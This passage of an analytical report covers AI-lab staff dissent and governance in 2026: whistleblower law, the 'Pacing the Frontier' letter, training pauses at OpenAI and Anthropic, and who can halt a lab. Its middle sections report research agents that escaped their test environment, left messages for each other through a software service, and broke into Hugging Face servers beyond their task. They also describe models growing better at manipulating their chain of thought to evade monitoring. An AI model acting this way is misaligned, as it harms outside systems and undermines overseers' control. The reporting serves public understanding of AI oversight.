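A dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 shows how easily a warning can fall outside the new law. The company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, reportedly after it checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. The three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). They deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the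 company. Greenblatt is not a public authority or an OpenAI manager, so SB 53 would not protect what they told him. Their claim would be much stronger if they could show that OpenAI fired them for raising concerns internally.

Twenty House Democrats asked Altman to explain the dismissals and to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. Whatever OpenAI's real reason, other employees now know that talking privately with an outside safety researcher can get them fired. That makes it riskier for them to find out who else shares their worries.

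### Refusing to work

SB 53's whistleblower provisions, Senator Chuck Grassley's bill and the EU directive all protect people who pass on information, but none gives an engineer a general right to refuse to train or release a model. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the senator's office, describes the bill as shielding the communications of people who make disclosures. US workplace-safety law protects some refusals, but only where workers themselves face an immediate danger of death or serious injury. Labour law protects many strikes over pay and conditions, but a strike over what a company's product might do to the public has a much weaker claim to protection.

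Under a narrow exception in an older part of California's labour code, an employer may not punish an employee for refusing to take part in an activity that would break the law. SB 53 has made this exception more useful by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a company's framework requires a certain test before release and a manager orders an engineer to release the model without it, the engineer may have a legal right to refuse.

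No known case has tested whether the law protects an engineer at an AI company who refuses to take part in illegal activity. Refusing is riskier than reporting a violation, which requires only reasonable cause to believe that one occurred. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a California appeals court held that an employee who refuses to take part must show that the activity would actually have broken the law. The company can also change its framework if it publishes a justification, and an engineer who then refused the same order would probably have no protection.

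## The 2026 staff letter "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to help make it possible to slow AI development. The Right to Warn letter two years earlier had 13 signatories, and most of those who still worked at a lab signed anonymously. The new letter was much safer to sign because Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it himself.

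### A request for tools

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that labs may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. The signatories write that society may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research done largely by AI.

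The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) and many critics missed this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". The signatories also set no deadline and didn't say which tools they had in mind.

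It is less clear who organised the letter. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If so, the letter was only partly a staff initiative. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" said the "PTF people" had preferred to list him under that name, so some separate group was evidently managing the list.

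### Who signed

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved the list of signatories from the first evening, with 867 named and 267 anonymous. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes Andrew Trask's estimates of the share of each lab's workforce that signed. Trask used slightly higher counts from the same evening and took workforce sizes from LinkedIn.

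| Employer | Signatories in the saved list | Estimated share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate |
| Others | 18 | No estimate |

The shares of staff who signed are rough estimates. LinkedIn listed 5,567 people at Anthropic, but Stephanie Palazzolo had put its staff at around 3,000 in May, which would make the share about 18%. For Google, Trask used a headcount of about 10,200, which seems to cover mainly Google DeepMind, although some signatories worked elsewhere in the company. Around 0.1% of Google's whole workforce signed, compared with roughly 0.5% for the April petition against classified military work.

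The signatories were unusually senior. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, along with Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and several of Anthropic's founders. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of Anthropic's base models, also signed. In Capozza's terms, the signatories held a much larger share of the pivotal weight at these labs than of the headcount. According to Mowshowitz, the only conspicuous absence was xAI, by then part of SpaceX.

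By the next day the letter had 1,224 signatories. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* soon reported more than 1,290, including Ilya Sutskever, and Willison counted 1,324 at the start of August. That is a rise of only 17% in about five days. In Granovetter's model, when a thousand names appear at once, everyone who was waiting for a crowd should join, so either few people were waiting or the organisers had already reached most of them. Bloomberg had reported that the letter was circulating. Collecting names before publication would also have meant that nobody had to be seen as the first to sign.

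### Why so many people signed

A week before the letter came out, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. In a comment on the letter, Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called the break-in a "clear and undeniable warning sign". Staff could also see AI changing their own work. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote that a year earlier he had written his own code, but now he gave Claude instructions and it ran the experiments. In June Anthropic had disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and had called for a globally coordinated way to pause.

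The demand was modest enough that people who disagreed about the danger could sign the same text. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think AI was advancing dangerously fast yet but wanted the option of slowing it. David Clyde, who works on training OpenAI's models, was "quite afraid" of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good if governments did it badly, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to one improvised in a crisis. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted".

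Mowshowitz attributes much of this to the letter's wording. "Pacing" sounds milder than "pausing", and signatories did not have to endorse a particular view of how likely AI is to kill everyone. He reads a phrase about building on existing monitoring of new models as a pitch to the White House. Officials had recently made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI delay the full release of one of its own, so the signatories were asking for help from a government that had already held models back.

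Because the letter addressed the government, employees could also sign it without accusing their managers of anything. The letter blamed competition, a complaint that employees at every lab could share. An engineer who would never ask OpenAI to stop while Anthropic carried on could sign alongside 533 people from Anthropic. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that the agreement was "striking" in an industry so full of bitter rivalries.

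The employers' approval reduced *k*, what a person stands to lose if the attempt fails, almost to zero for staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. It may even have made some people uncomfortable about not signing, as with OpenAI's 2023 staff letter. But someone who signed to please a manager would presumably have used their name, so this pressure doesn't explain the 267 anonymous signatures well.

Anthropic had the highest share of signatories and a chief executive who signed. This fits the idea that employers' approval mattered, but Anthropic also recruits people who worry about AI. Meta is a better test. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, criticised rival labs' discourse as "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Sixty-two people from Meta still signed, so a chief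 executive's approval wasn't essential, though it probably explains some of the difference in numbers between the two companies.

### What a public list can do

John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that once people in China, in the United States and at the various labs can see that the others also want to slow down, "that's when coordination becomes possible."

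With the public list, an engineer at OpenAI can see Pachocki's name next to Amodei's and be confident that both men have seen the list too. She can also find people on her own team to talk to, although the anonymous signatures add to the total without helping her do this. If each lab had surveyed its staff privately instead, she would still have had to guess what Anthropic's staff thought.

The list is less useful to her for predicting what her colleagues would do, because the letter's mild wording attracted more signatures but made each one less informative. Suppose she would support delaying a model if 200 others at OpenAI did. The list has 330 names from OpenAI. If 40% of them would support a delay, she has 132 allies, which is too few, and if 70% would, she has 231, which is enough. Hadfield and Clyde show how much the signers' opinions varied. Only 70 people left comments on the first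 day, so she would have to ask most of the others what they think.

Outsiders revised their expectations too. Daniel Kokotajlo became noticeably more optimistic about how carefully the world would handle AI, though he stressed that his probabilities were guesses and that they also reflected other recent evidence.

### A cheap signature

No signatory promised to stop work, give up pay or refuse to release a model. Signing a letter that your employer welcomes requires almost no sacrifice, unlike Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. The letter is therefore good evidence that many people at the labs wanted the option to slow down, but weak evidence that they would make sacrifices for it.

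One reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that staff letters work when they put pressure on management, as in 2023, but that this one was aimed at US policy. The reader compared it to physicists' letters against nuclear weapons, which politicians largely ignored even though physicists had built the bombs. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that credible public statements help by giving officials political cover to act. Both could be right, since cover helps only officials who already want to act.

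The best defence of a low-risk letter is that people need to see that others agree before they can safely take action that would be risky alone. Few engineers will refuse to train a model if they think they are the only one worried about it, and a thousand low-risk signatures can correct that impression. Clyde, who wanted a slowdown soon, thought showing broad agreement was "a valuable step". But the letter could delay riskier action if people feel they have done their duty by signing, or if they wait for Washington to reply.

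Later actions by some signatories give the defence limited support. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, and Evan Hubinger, who publicly agreed with him, had both signed. But Coxon left alone, and nothing suggests that he first used the list of signatories to look for others who would leave with him. Sofia Liguori of Google also signed and later resigned, but over military contracts. No group of signatories is known to have stopped work or threatened to.

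### Objections to the letter

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, welcomed the statement but thought it was "softpedaling". The signatories begin by saying that AI could make the future dramatically better. Soares compared this to engineers who think a bridge might well collapse but open their joint statement by praising the shorter commutes. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean today's security failures to a reader and human extinction to a signatory. He would have preferred a sentence about the option to stop before automated research gets out of control.

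Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but supported the final text, because he thought many people would not have signed a letter containing the word "stop". That is probably true of people like Hadfield. Whether leaving the word out was worth it depends on the letter's aim. More names were better for showing politicians that the labs agreed, but a shorter list of people who had asked for a halt would have been more useful for finding out who would support one.

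Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected more bluntly: "It is their company. They could just stop." This is unfair to a junior engineer, whose refusal would barely slow a lab down. Amodei can't dismiss it as easily, because he can delay Anthropic's models even if he can't delay anyone else's. He could reply that a rival would take the lead, but that is a much stronger reason not to stop completely than not to try smaller measures alone. In his comment, Schulman urged labs to start designing such mechanisms without waiting for the government.

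Other critics suspected that the leading labs wanted rules that would keep competitors out, though The Next Web points out that this motive is unproven. If everyone at the frontier slowed down together, the leading companies might well keep their lead. But a real slowdown would also be expensive for a company like Anthropic, which has hundreds of billions of dollars of computing to pay for. The suspicion would be stronger if the signatories had asked for licences or restrictions on small developers, but they asked for neither.

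The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if US labs paced themselves. The signatories had partly anticipated this by asking for an international effort, though they didn't explain how to get China to join. Some signatories were among those who feared overreach. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate control of AI in a few hands, and that working on the problem early was the best way to avoid this. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI worried that rules covering only public models would push the most capable systems into private use.

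Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, objects to leaving the decision to labs or governments and proposes an international citizens' assembly instead. That would address some of the suspicion about motives, but an assembly that voted to slow AI would still need tools to check whether the labs had done so.

### The response up to December

The day after the letter's publication, Altman said he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI. By then he had also said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause some of its training, which the letter had not asked any lab to do. Congressman Ted Lieu linked the letter to his proposed "kill switch" bill.

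In September, a few days after Coxon resigned, Amodei went further than the text he had signed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) borrows the letter's title and links to it, but he wanted labs to slow the improvement of their models, rather than just prepare to. His reasons were the speed at which AI was helping to build better AI and the Hugging Face break-in. He explained that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training.

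His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each lab, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to only the first step. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers supported the call, while policymakers were divided.

President Trump was not persuaded. According to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces". In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) writes that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" sets him apart even from China's leader, Xi Jinping. Trump had economic reasons to resist, because about 40% of the US stock market depended on optimism about AI, by Axios's estimate.

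On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The commitments are voluntary and create no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House also agreed with China that month to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help the two governments coordinate a slowdown if they wanted one, but neither it nor the accord is the international effort to build pacing tools that the letter's signatories had requested.

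Anthropic has come closer to building one of those tools. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) reports that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could in principle tell outsiders whether a lab was keeping a promise to slow down. It is hard to credit the letter with this, because Amodei could have invited the evaluators without it, and he attributes his change of mind to other events. He also outlines a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

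## OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, three weeks after the staff letter, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. The company had never before paused development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Unlike the directors in 2023, the people who announced the pause already ran the company, and no employees are known to have resisted it.

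### The break-in at Hugging Face

The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that the break-in that preceded the pause happened between 10 and 12 July, when OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, published in September, wrongly dates the break-in to August, and ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) wrongly dates it to late July.

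In May, OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Many copies of a model, called agents, were supposed to work on separate tasks without contacting each other or the internet. On 12 May, one agent left a note for the others in Artifactory, a service that supplied their test environments with software. Two weeks later, an agent used Artifactory to get online. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the service. Engineers rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the messages, and restarted the company's cybersecurity tests. By 8 July, the agents were exchanging messages again.

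The agents were working on a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and nearly all the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. Some agents went looking for solutions at Hugging Face. They got in using passwords left exposed online and previously unknown software flaws, then ran commands on dozens of servers. Most of these agents already had the answer they needed, but carried on because the public version of the test also checked how an agent had found the answer. OpenAI's internal version didn't check this, so the break-in gained them nothing.

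### What stopped, and for how long

OpenAI began halting work as soon as it discovered the agents' activity on 19 July. It extended the restrictions in August because of Astra, an unreleased model that was unusually good at hacking.

| Work | What OpenAI did | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| The research model mainly responsible | Shut it down and encrypted it | Not known to have resumed |
| Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Paused them at once | One by one, under tighter controls |
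| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, including some of Astra's | Paused it for two weeks | Before the announcement on 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Held it back | 28 August |
| Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Paused it from 7 August | As each piece met the rules |
| Smaller training runs, safety tests and customer products | Continued most of them | – |

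The August announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), doesn't say when the two-week pause began. Altman had mentioned a pause in training by 29 July, so it probably began in July. If so, most of the pause had passed before the public learned about it.

The largest run was to wait until smaller experiments had produced more evidence that the models were aligned, meaning that they behaved as their developers intended. OpenAI didn't publish a score that the models had to reach, or name an outsider who had to agree. On 26 August it said the run was still on hold, but it restarted the run two days later. It announced the restart on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), adding that it was still holding back some small experiments. On 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

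That month another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). On 23 October OpenAI said it had resumed training, this time with no internet access during frontier training (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). Cutting models off from the internet had been one of the main purposes of the first pause, so OpenAI evidently ended that pause before it had fully done so.

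### Who decided, and why

OpenAI's statements use "we" throughout and don't name who made the decision. Altman defended it as his own view, telling TIME that "I think it is a good time to slow down" (Techmeme's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development was caused*). OpenAI's first disclosure of the break-in (OpenAI, 2026) says the company was regularly briefing its Safety and Security Committee on the new controls, but nothing suggests that the committee imposed the pause. It is fairly safe to infer that Altman ordered it.

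OpenAI gave several reasons for the pause. It told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and also cited Astra's hacking ability. Yet in its September account, it said that it stopped training after the break-in to secure the systems it trained on. These statements are compatible if the break-in started the pause and Astra prolonged it. Altman also told the journalist Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Mowshowitz, in his newsletter, thezvi, thought this was perhaps the main reason. Outsiders can't easily check, since they haven't seen the models.

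OpenAI says the pause was expensive. Its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Experts told Fortune that investigating the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million in computing, which is at most 0.03% of the $50 billion OpenAI expected to spend on computing this year. The delay to research may have cost far more, but OpenAI has not given a figure.

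### What part the researchers played

In late May, one team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with the crash in early July didn't know about the board or understand what the messages meant. So some employees knew the most important fact about the danger six weeks before the break-in, but it never became common knowledge among the people who could have stopped the tests. Two employees had also warned executives about poor monitoring months earlier, but this didn't lead to a pause. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

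Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, said there was "a lot of real concern internally" after the break-in because the problem had turned out to be older and more widespread than researchers first thought (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*). Shipper doesn't work at OpenAI, so this is second-hand, and it describes concern rather than pressure on management. Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom argued that even more researchers would have left without a pause (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). *OpenAI blinks first* also lists recent departures, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, but doesn't say that they left over the break-in. Executives may well have thought about who would quit next, but no source shows that they did.

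The employee who posts as "roon" suggested the staff letter deserved some credit, asking whether the pauses were a "Pacing the Frontier success story?" OpenAI had restricted its riskiest research the week before the letter came out, so the letter can't have caused those restrictions, but it might have influenced the later decision to hold back the largest run. The 330 OpenAI names on a public list could also have reassured executives that staff would accept a slowdown, though this is speculation.

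Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, had more influence than most insiders. In November 2023 he resigned within hours of Altman's dismissal and helped defeat the directors. This time he signed the staff letter and presented the pause to reporters, telling them labs needed tools to coordinate this kind of pacing.

Pachocki (2026) explained his worries in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September, nine days after the large run restarted. He describes two ways of training a model to behave well, and a weakness in each. Developers can reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, but the model may not behave well in situations that the training didn't cover. In July, for example, the agents refrained from tricking people but not from breaking into servers. Developers can also build on the decent behaviour that a model picks up from the text it learns from. But if they then train it hard on very difficult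 goals, it can learn to use decent-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves them.

Because neither method is reliable, OpenAI depends heavily on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Pachocki reports that this monitoring is becoming less dependable because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. He concludes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

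His essay does not call for a halt. He thinks developers need powerful AI to defend against other people's AI, and he says OpenAI is directing its research towards systems that improve themselves because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. The words "for much longer" also allow a lab to continue at full speed for a while. The essay is good evidence that a very senior insider supported slowing down. It can't show that he caused the pause, though as chief scientist he presumably had a say in which training runs went ahead.

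### The promise to stop at "critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a voluntary safety policy that it first published in 2023, defines a "critical" level of hacking ability. A model can reach this level in either of two ways:

- It finds unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real systems and builds working attacks on them, without human help.
- It devises and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

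At that level the policy says OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards.

Four days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, several outside experts said its models seemed to have already crossed this threshold. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who thought the model looked "awfully like" a critical one. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project agreed on a "plain reading", but admitted that the phrase about all severity levels left room for argument. The agents might have needed to show that they could take over a computer's operating system at the deepest level.

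The critics have a better case under the second route to "critical", which doesn't mention severity. Their case depends on whether Hugging Face counted as a well-defended target and whether "solve this test" counted as a general goal. The agents used exposed passwords, which makes the attack look less impressive, but they also found several unknown flaws.

OpenAI didn't answer when Fortune asked whether the models had met the standard. It called the incident unprecedented and said it was conducting a review with outside advisers. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, "high", one level below critical. It also said it could not rule out a critical rating for Astra, which had taken no part in the break-in. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was critical and called it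 the first model to receive that rating. OpenAI therefore doesn't seem to regard the research model behind the break-in as critical, but its statements don't explain why.

OpenAI had shut that model down anyway, so the rating would have made little difference to the model itself. But a critical rating in July would have obliged OpenAI to halt development under a rule it had already published. Without one, executives could decide for themselves which work to pause.

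They kept much of that freedom even when they applied the policy to Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework, but OpenAI paused only the work that failed its new security rules, rather than all development. OpenAI could reply that the policy lets work continue once the company has specified adequate standards, and that it had done so. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the July tests, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems, while Sol without its usual safeguards tried 56% of the time.

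These are substantial improvements, but OpenAI ran the tests and judged the results itself. It was also rewriting the framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). How far a policy like this can bind the company that wrote it depends on the lab's formal powers.

### Anthropic's reasons for not pausing

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had published. In February it had already weakened its 2023 commitment to pause when its models outpaced its safeguards, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on.

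The first argument is about Anthropic's own models and the second is about its competitors. Someone who accepts the second would oppose pausing alone even if the safeguards were poor, unless continuing was more dangerous than falling behind. OpenAI paused some of its work despite facing the same competitors, which suggests that it could pause briefly and partially without falling too far behind, but is little evidence about a long pause.

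Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, suggested three explanations for the difference between the companies. Anthropic's alignment work might be ahead, its unreleased models might be less capable, or it might have seen warning signs that it hadn't discussed. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The pause followed two incidents in which its models had taken unauthorised actions, one of them during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute.

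Anthropic told Axios that it had used its pause to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)). That doesn't strictly contradict its August position, which was about whether its models had become too capable to continue. But someone who read only the August report would have thought Anthropic saw no need to stop anything. If its pause was already under way in mid-August, which seems likely, both labs had stopped some training at about the same time without the public knowing. OpenAI's staff and executives couldn't have been reassured by Anthropic's pause if they hadn't heard about it.

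### Critics of a short pause

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI, said keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause". He wanted governments to stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems immediately. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but objected to "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify. He also thought both companies still lacked serious controls to prevent another incident.

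Helen Toner, who had voted to dismiss Altman, approved of the pause. To her, pacing means that a lab gives itself "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes. A six-week delay could therefore be enough, but someone has to judge whether the lab has met those standards. OpenAI made that judgement itself, and the second incident in September suggests that it was too generous.

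Adler's objection is harder to answer than Aguirre's. OpenAI never presented its pause as a way to stop superhuman AI, so it's unsurprising that it didn't. But outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for what it had stopped. Although the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour in the break-in, nobody is known to have checked the pause.

### Why nobody revolted

No public survey shows what OpenAI's staff thought of the pause, so any explanation of why they accepted it is an inference. Many may have agreed with it. About 3% of staff had signed a letter asking for the option to slow down, but that is weak evidence of what the other 97% thought.

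The most obvious difference from 2023 is that Altman supported the pause. In 2023 the directors had needed hundreds of people to accept a decision that their chief executive was fighting. In August 2026 an engineer who disliked the pause would have had to defy the chief executive and the chief scientist, with no rival leader to follow. Pachocki, whose resignation had hurt the directors in 2023, explained to reporters why the work had to wait.

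The break-in also gave everyone the same visible reason to stop. Employees in 2023 had only the phrase "not consistently candid", whereas this time they could read Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's admission, and knew that their colleagues had read them too. Schelling thought a shared "incident" like this could replace a leader's signal, and in this case the staff had that signal as well.

Few people had much reason to fight a pause this small. To use invented numbers, suppose an engineer would gain 0.1 (*b*) from ending a two-week pause early and would lose 1 (*k*) if the protest failed. By Ada's rule, the protest would need a 91% chance of success to be worth joining. If the pause were indefinite and ending it were worth 3, a 25% chance would be enough. The gain from ending the two-week pause early would also have shrunk every day as its scheduled end approached.

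The pause doesn't appear to have threatened anyone's job. OpenAI says it moved staff to security, safety and alignment work, and its product teams carried on. Several senior people left that summer, including the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, but no source connects their departures with the pause.

The pause probably didn't threaten employees' shares much either, though the evidence for that is weaker. In 2023 Altman's dismissal put a particular share sale at risk within weeks. In August 2026 OpenAI, valued at $852 billion in March, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a long delay could have reduced what investors would pay. But there was no public share price to fall. Heath doubted that a listed company could have made the same announcement without a strong market reaction. Once OpenAI's shares are trading, its employees can see within hours how much investors think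 a pause has cost them.

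## Formal powers to halt a lab

OpenAI's executives chose the August pause themselves, so it is weak evidence that anyone else could have forced them to stop. Since the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their rules on who can overrule management. OpenAI's safety committee has the legal authority to hold back a release and has delayed at least two. But no one outside management at either company has a clear and tested right to stop a training run.

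The holder of a power can stop something dangerous only if they hear about it in time and employees carry out the order. The table compares the main powers at the two companies on these points, as of December 2026.

| | OpenAI's safety committee | OpenAI Foundation's board | Anthropic's trust | The labs' own safety policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it? | Some of the nonprofit's directors | The nonprofit's directors | Up to five trustees | Management |
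| What triggers it? | Its own judgement | Its own judgement | Its own judgement | OpenAI: a "critical" model. Anthropic: nothing automatic |
| What does the holder hear? | What the company's board hears | The same, plus whatever it reasonably demands | Advance notice of a few major actions | Whatever staff report upwards |
| What does it cover? | Releases, and arguably training | Anything, through the company's directors | Anything, through the company's directors | OpenAI: training, internal use and release |
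| Who can remove the holder? | Presumably the foundation's board | Presumably its own majority | Fellow trustees choose successors; shareholders can change the trust | The company can rewrite the policy |
| Who carries out an order? | Management | New directors, then management | The trust's directors, then management | Management |
| Has anyone used it to stop work? | Yes, for two formal delays | No known case | No known case | Partly, at OpenAI in August 2026 |

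### OpenAI's foundation and its committee

In October 2025 OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business and a 26% stake in it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to the change in return for promises about that control.

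Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. It keeps these rights as long as it holds a special class of shares, which only its own board can decide to give up. If a majority of the foundation's board wanted to stop a training run, it could therefore replace the company's directors with people who would order the stop.

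The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the foundation's board, can act more quickly because it doesn't have to wait for a model to cross a threshold. It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model has passed the company's own risk tests.

The memorandum is less clear about whether the committee can halt training. The committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and OpenAI promised it a contract with "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in that area. This could cover a decision to start a dangerous training run, but a company lawyer could argue that the phrase "up to and including" makes halting a release the most the committee can demand. The contract might settle the question, but OpenAI hasn't published it. The question matters because OpenAI's agents broke into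 Hugging Face during internal testing, before any release.

Delaware obtained similar terms. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also said the committee could stop the release of a new product.

The agreements make it harder for OpenAI to weaken these powers quietly. The foundation must tell California in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, and give 21 days' written notice before agreeing to surrender its right to appoint directors. The state can hire experts to review such a change at the foundation's expense. It can also take disputes to a San Francisco court, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's consent. California can defend the committee's right to order a halt, though the memorandum doesn't let the state order one itself.

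### What the committee hears

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the safety information that its directors get, so he depends largely on what management chooses to tell the directors. The directors who dismissed Sam Altman also had to rely largely on management for information.

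The break-in shows how a warning can fail to reach the people with the power to act on it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups that campaigned against the restructuring, points out that OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to one of the company's tests by 27 June. They advised that stopping the test "was not required". The break-in came two weeks later, and it isn't publicly known whether the committee had heard anything by then.

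The memorandum gives the foundation an unusually strong right to information. The company must give it the free access to staff, research and models that it reasonably needs, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help the committee's part-time directors oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety.

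Most directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

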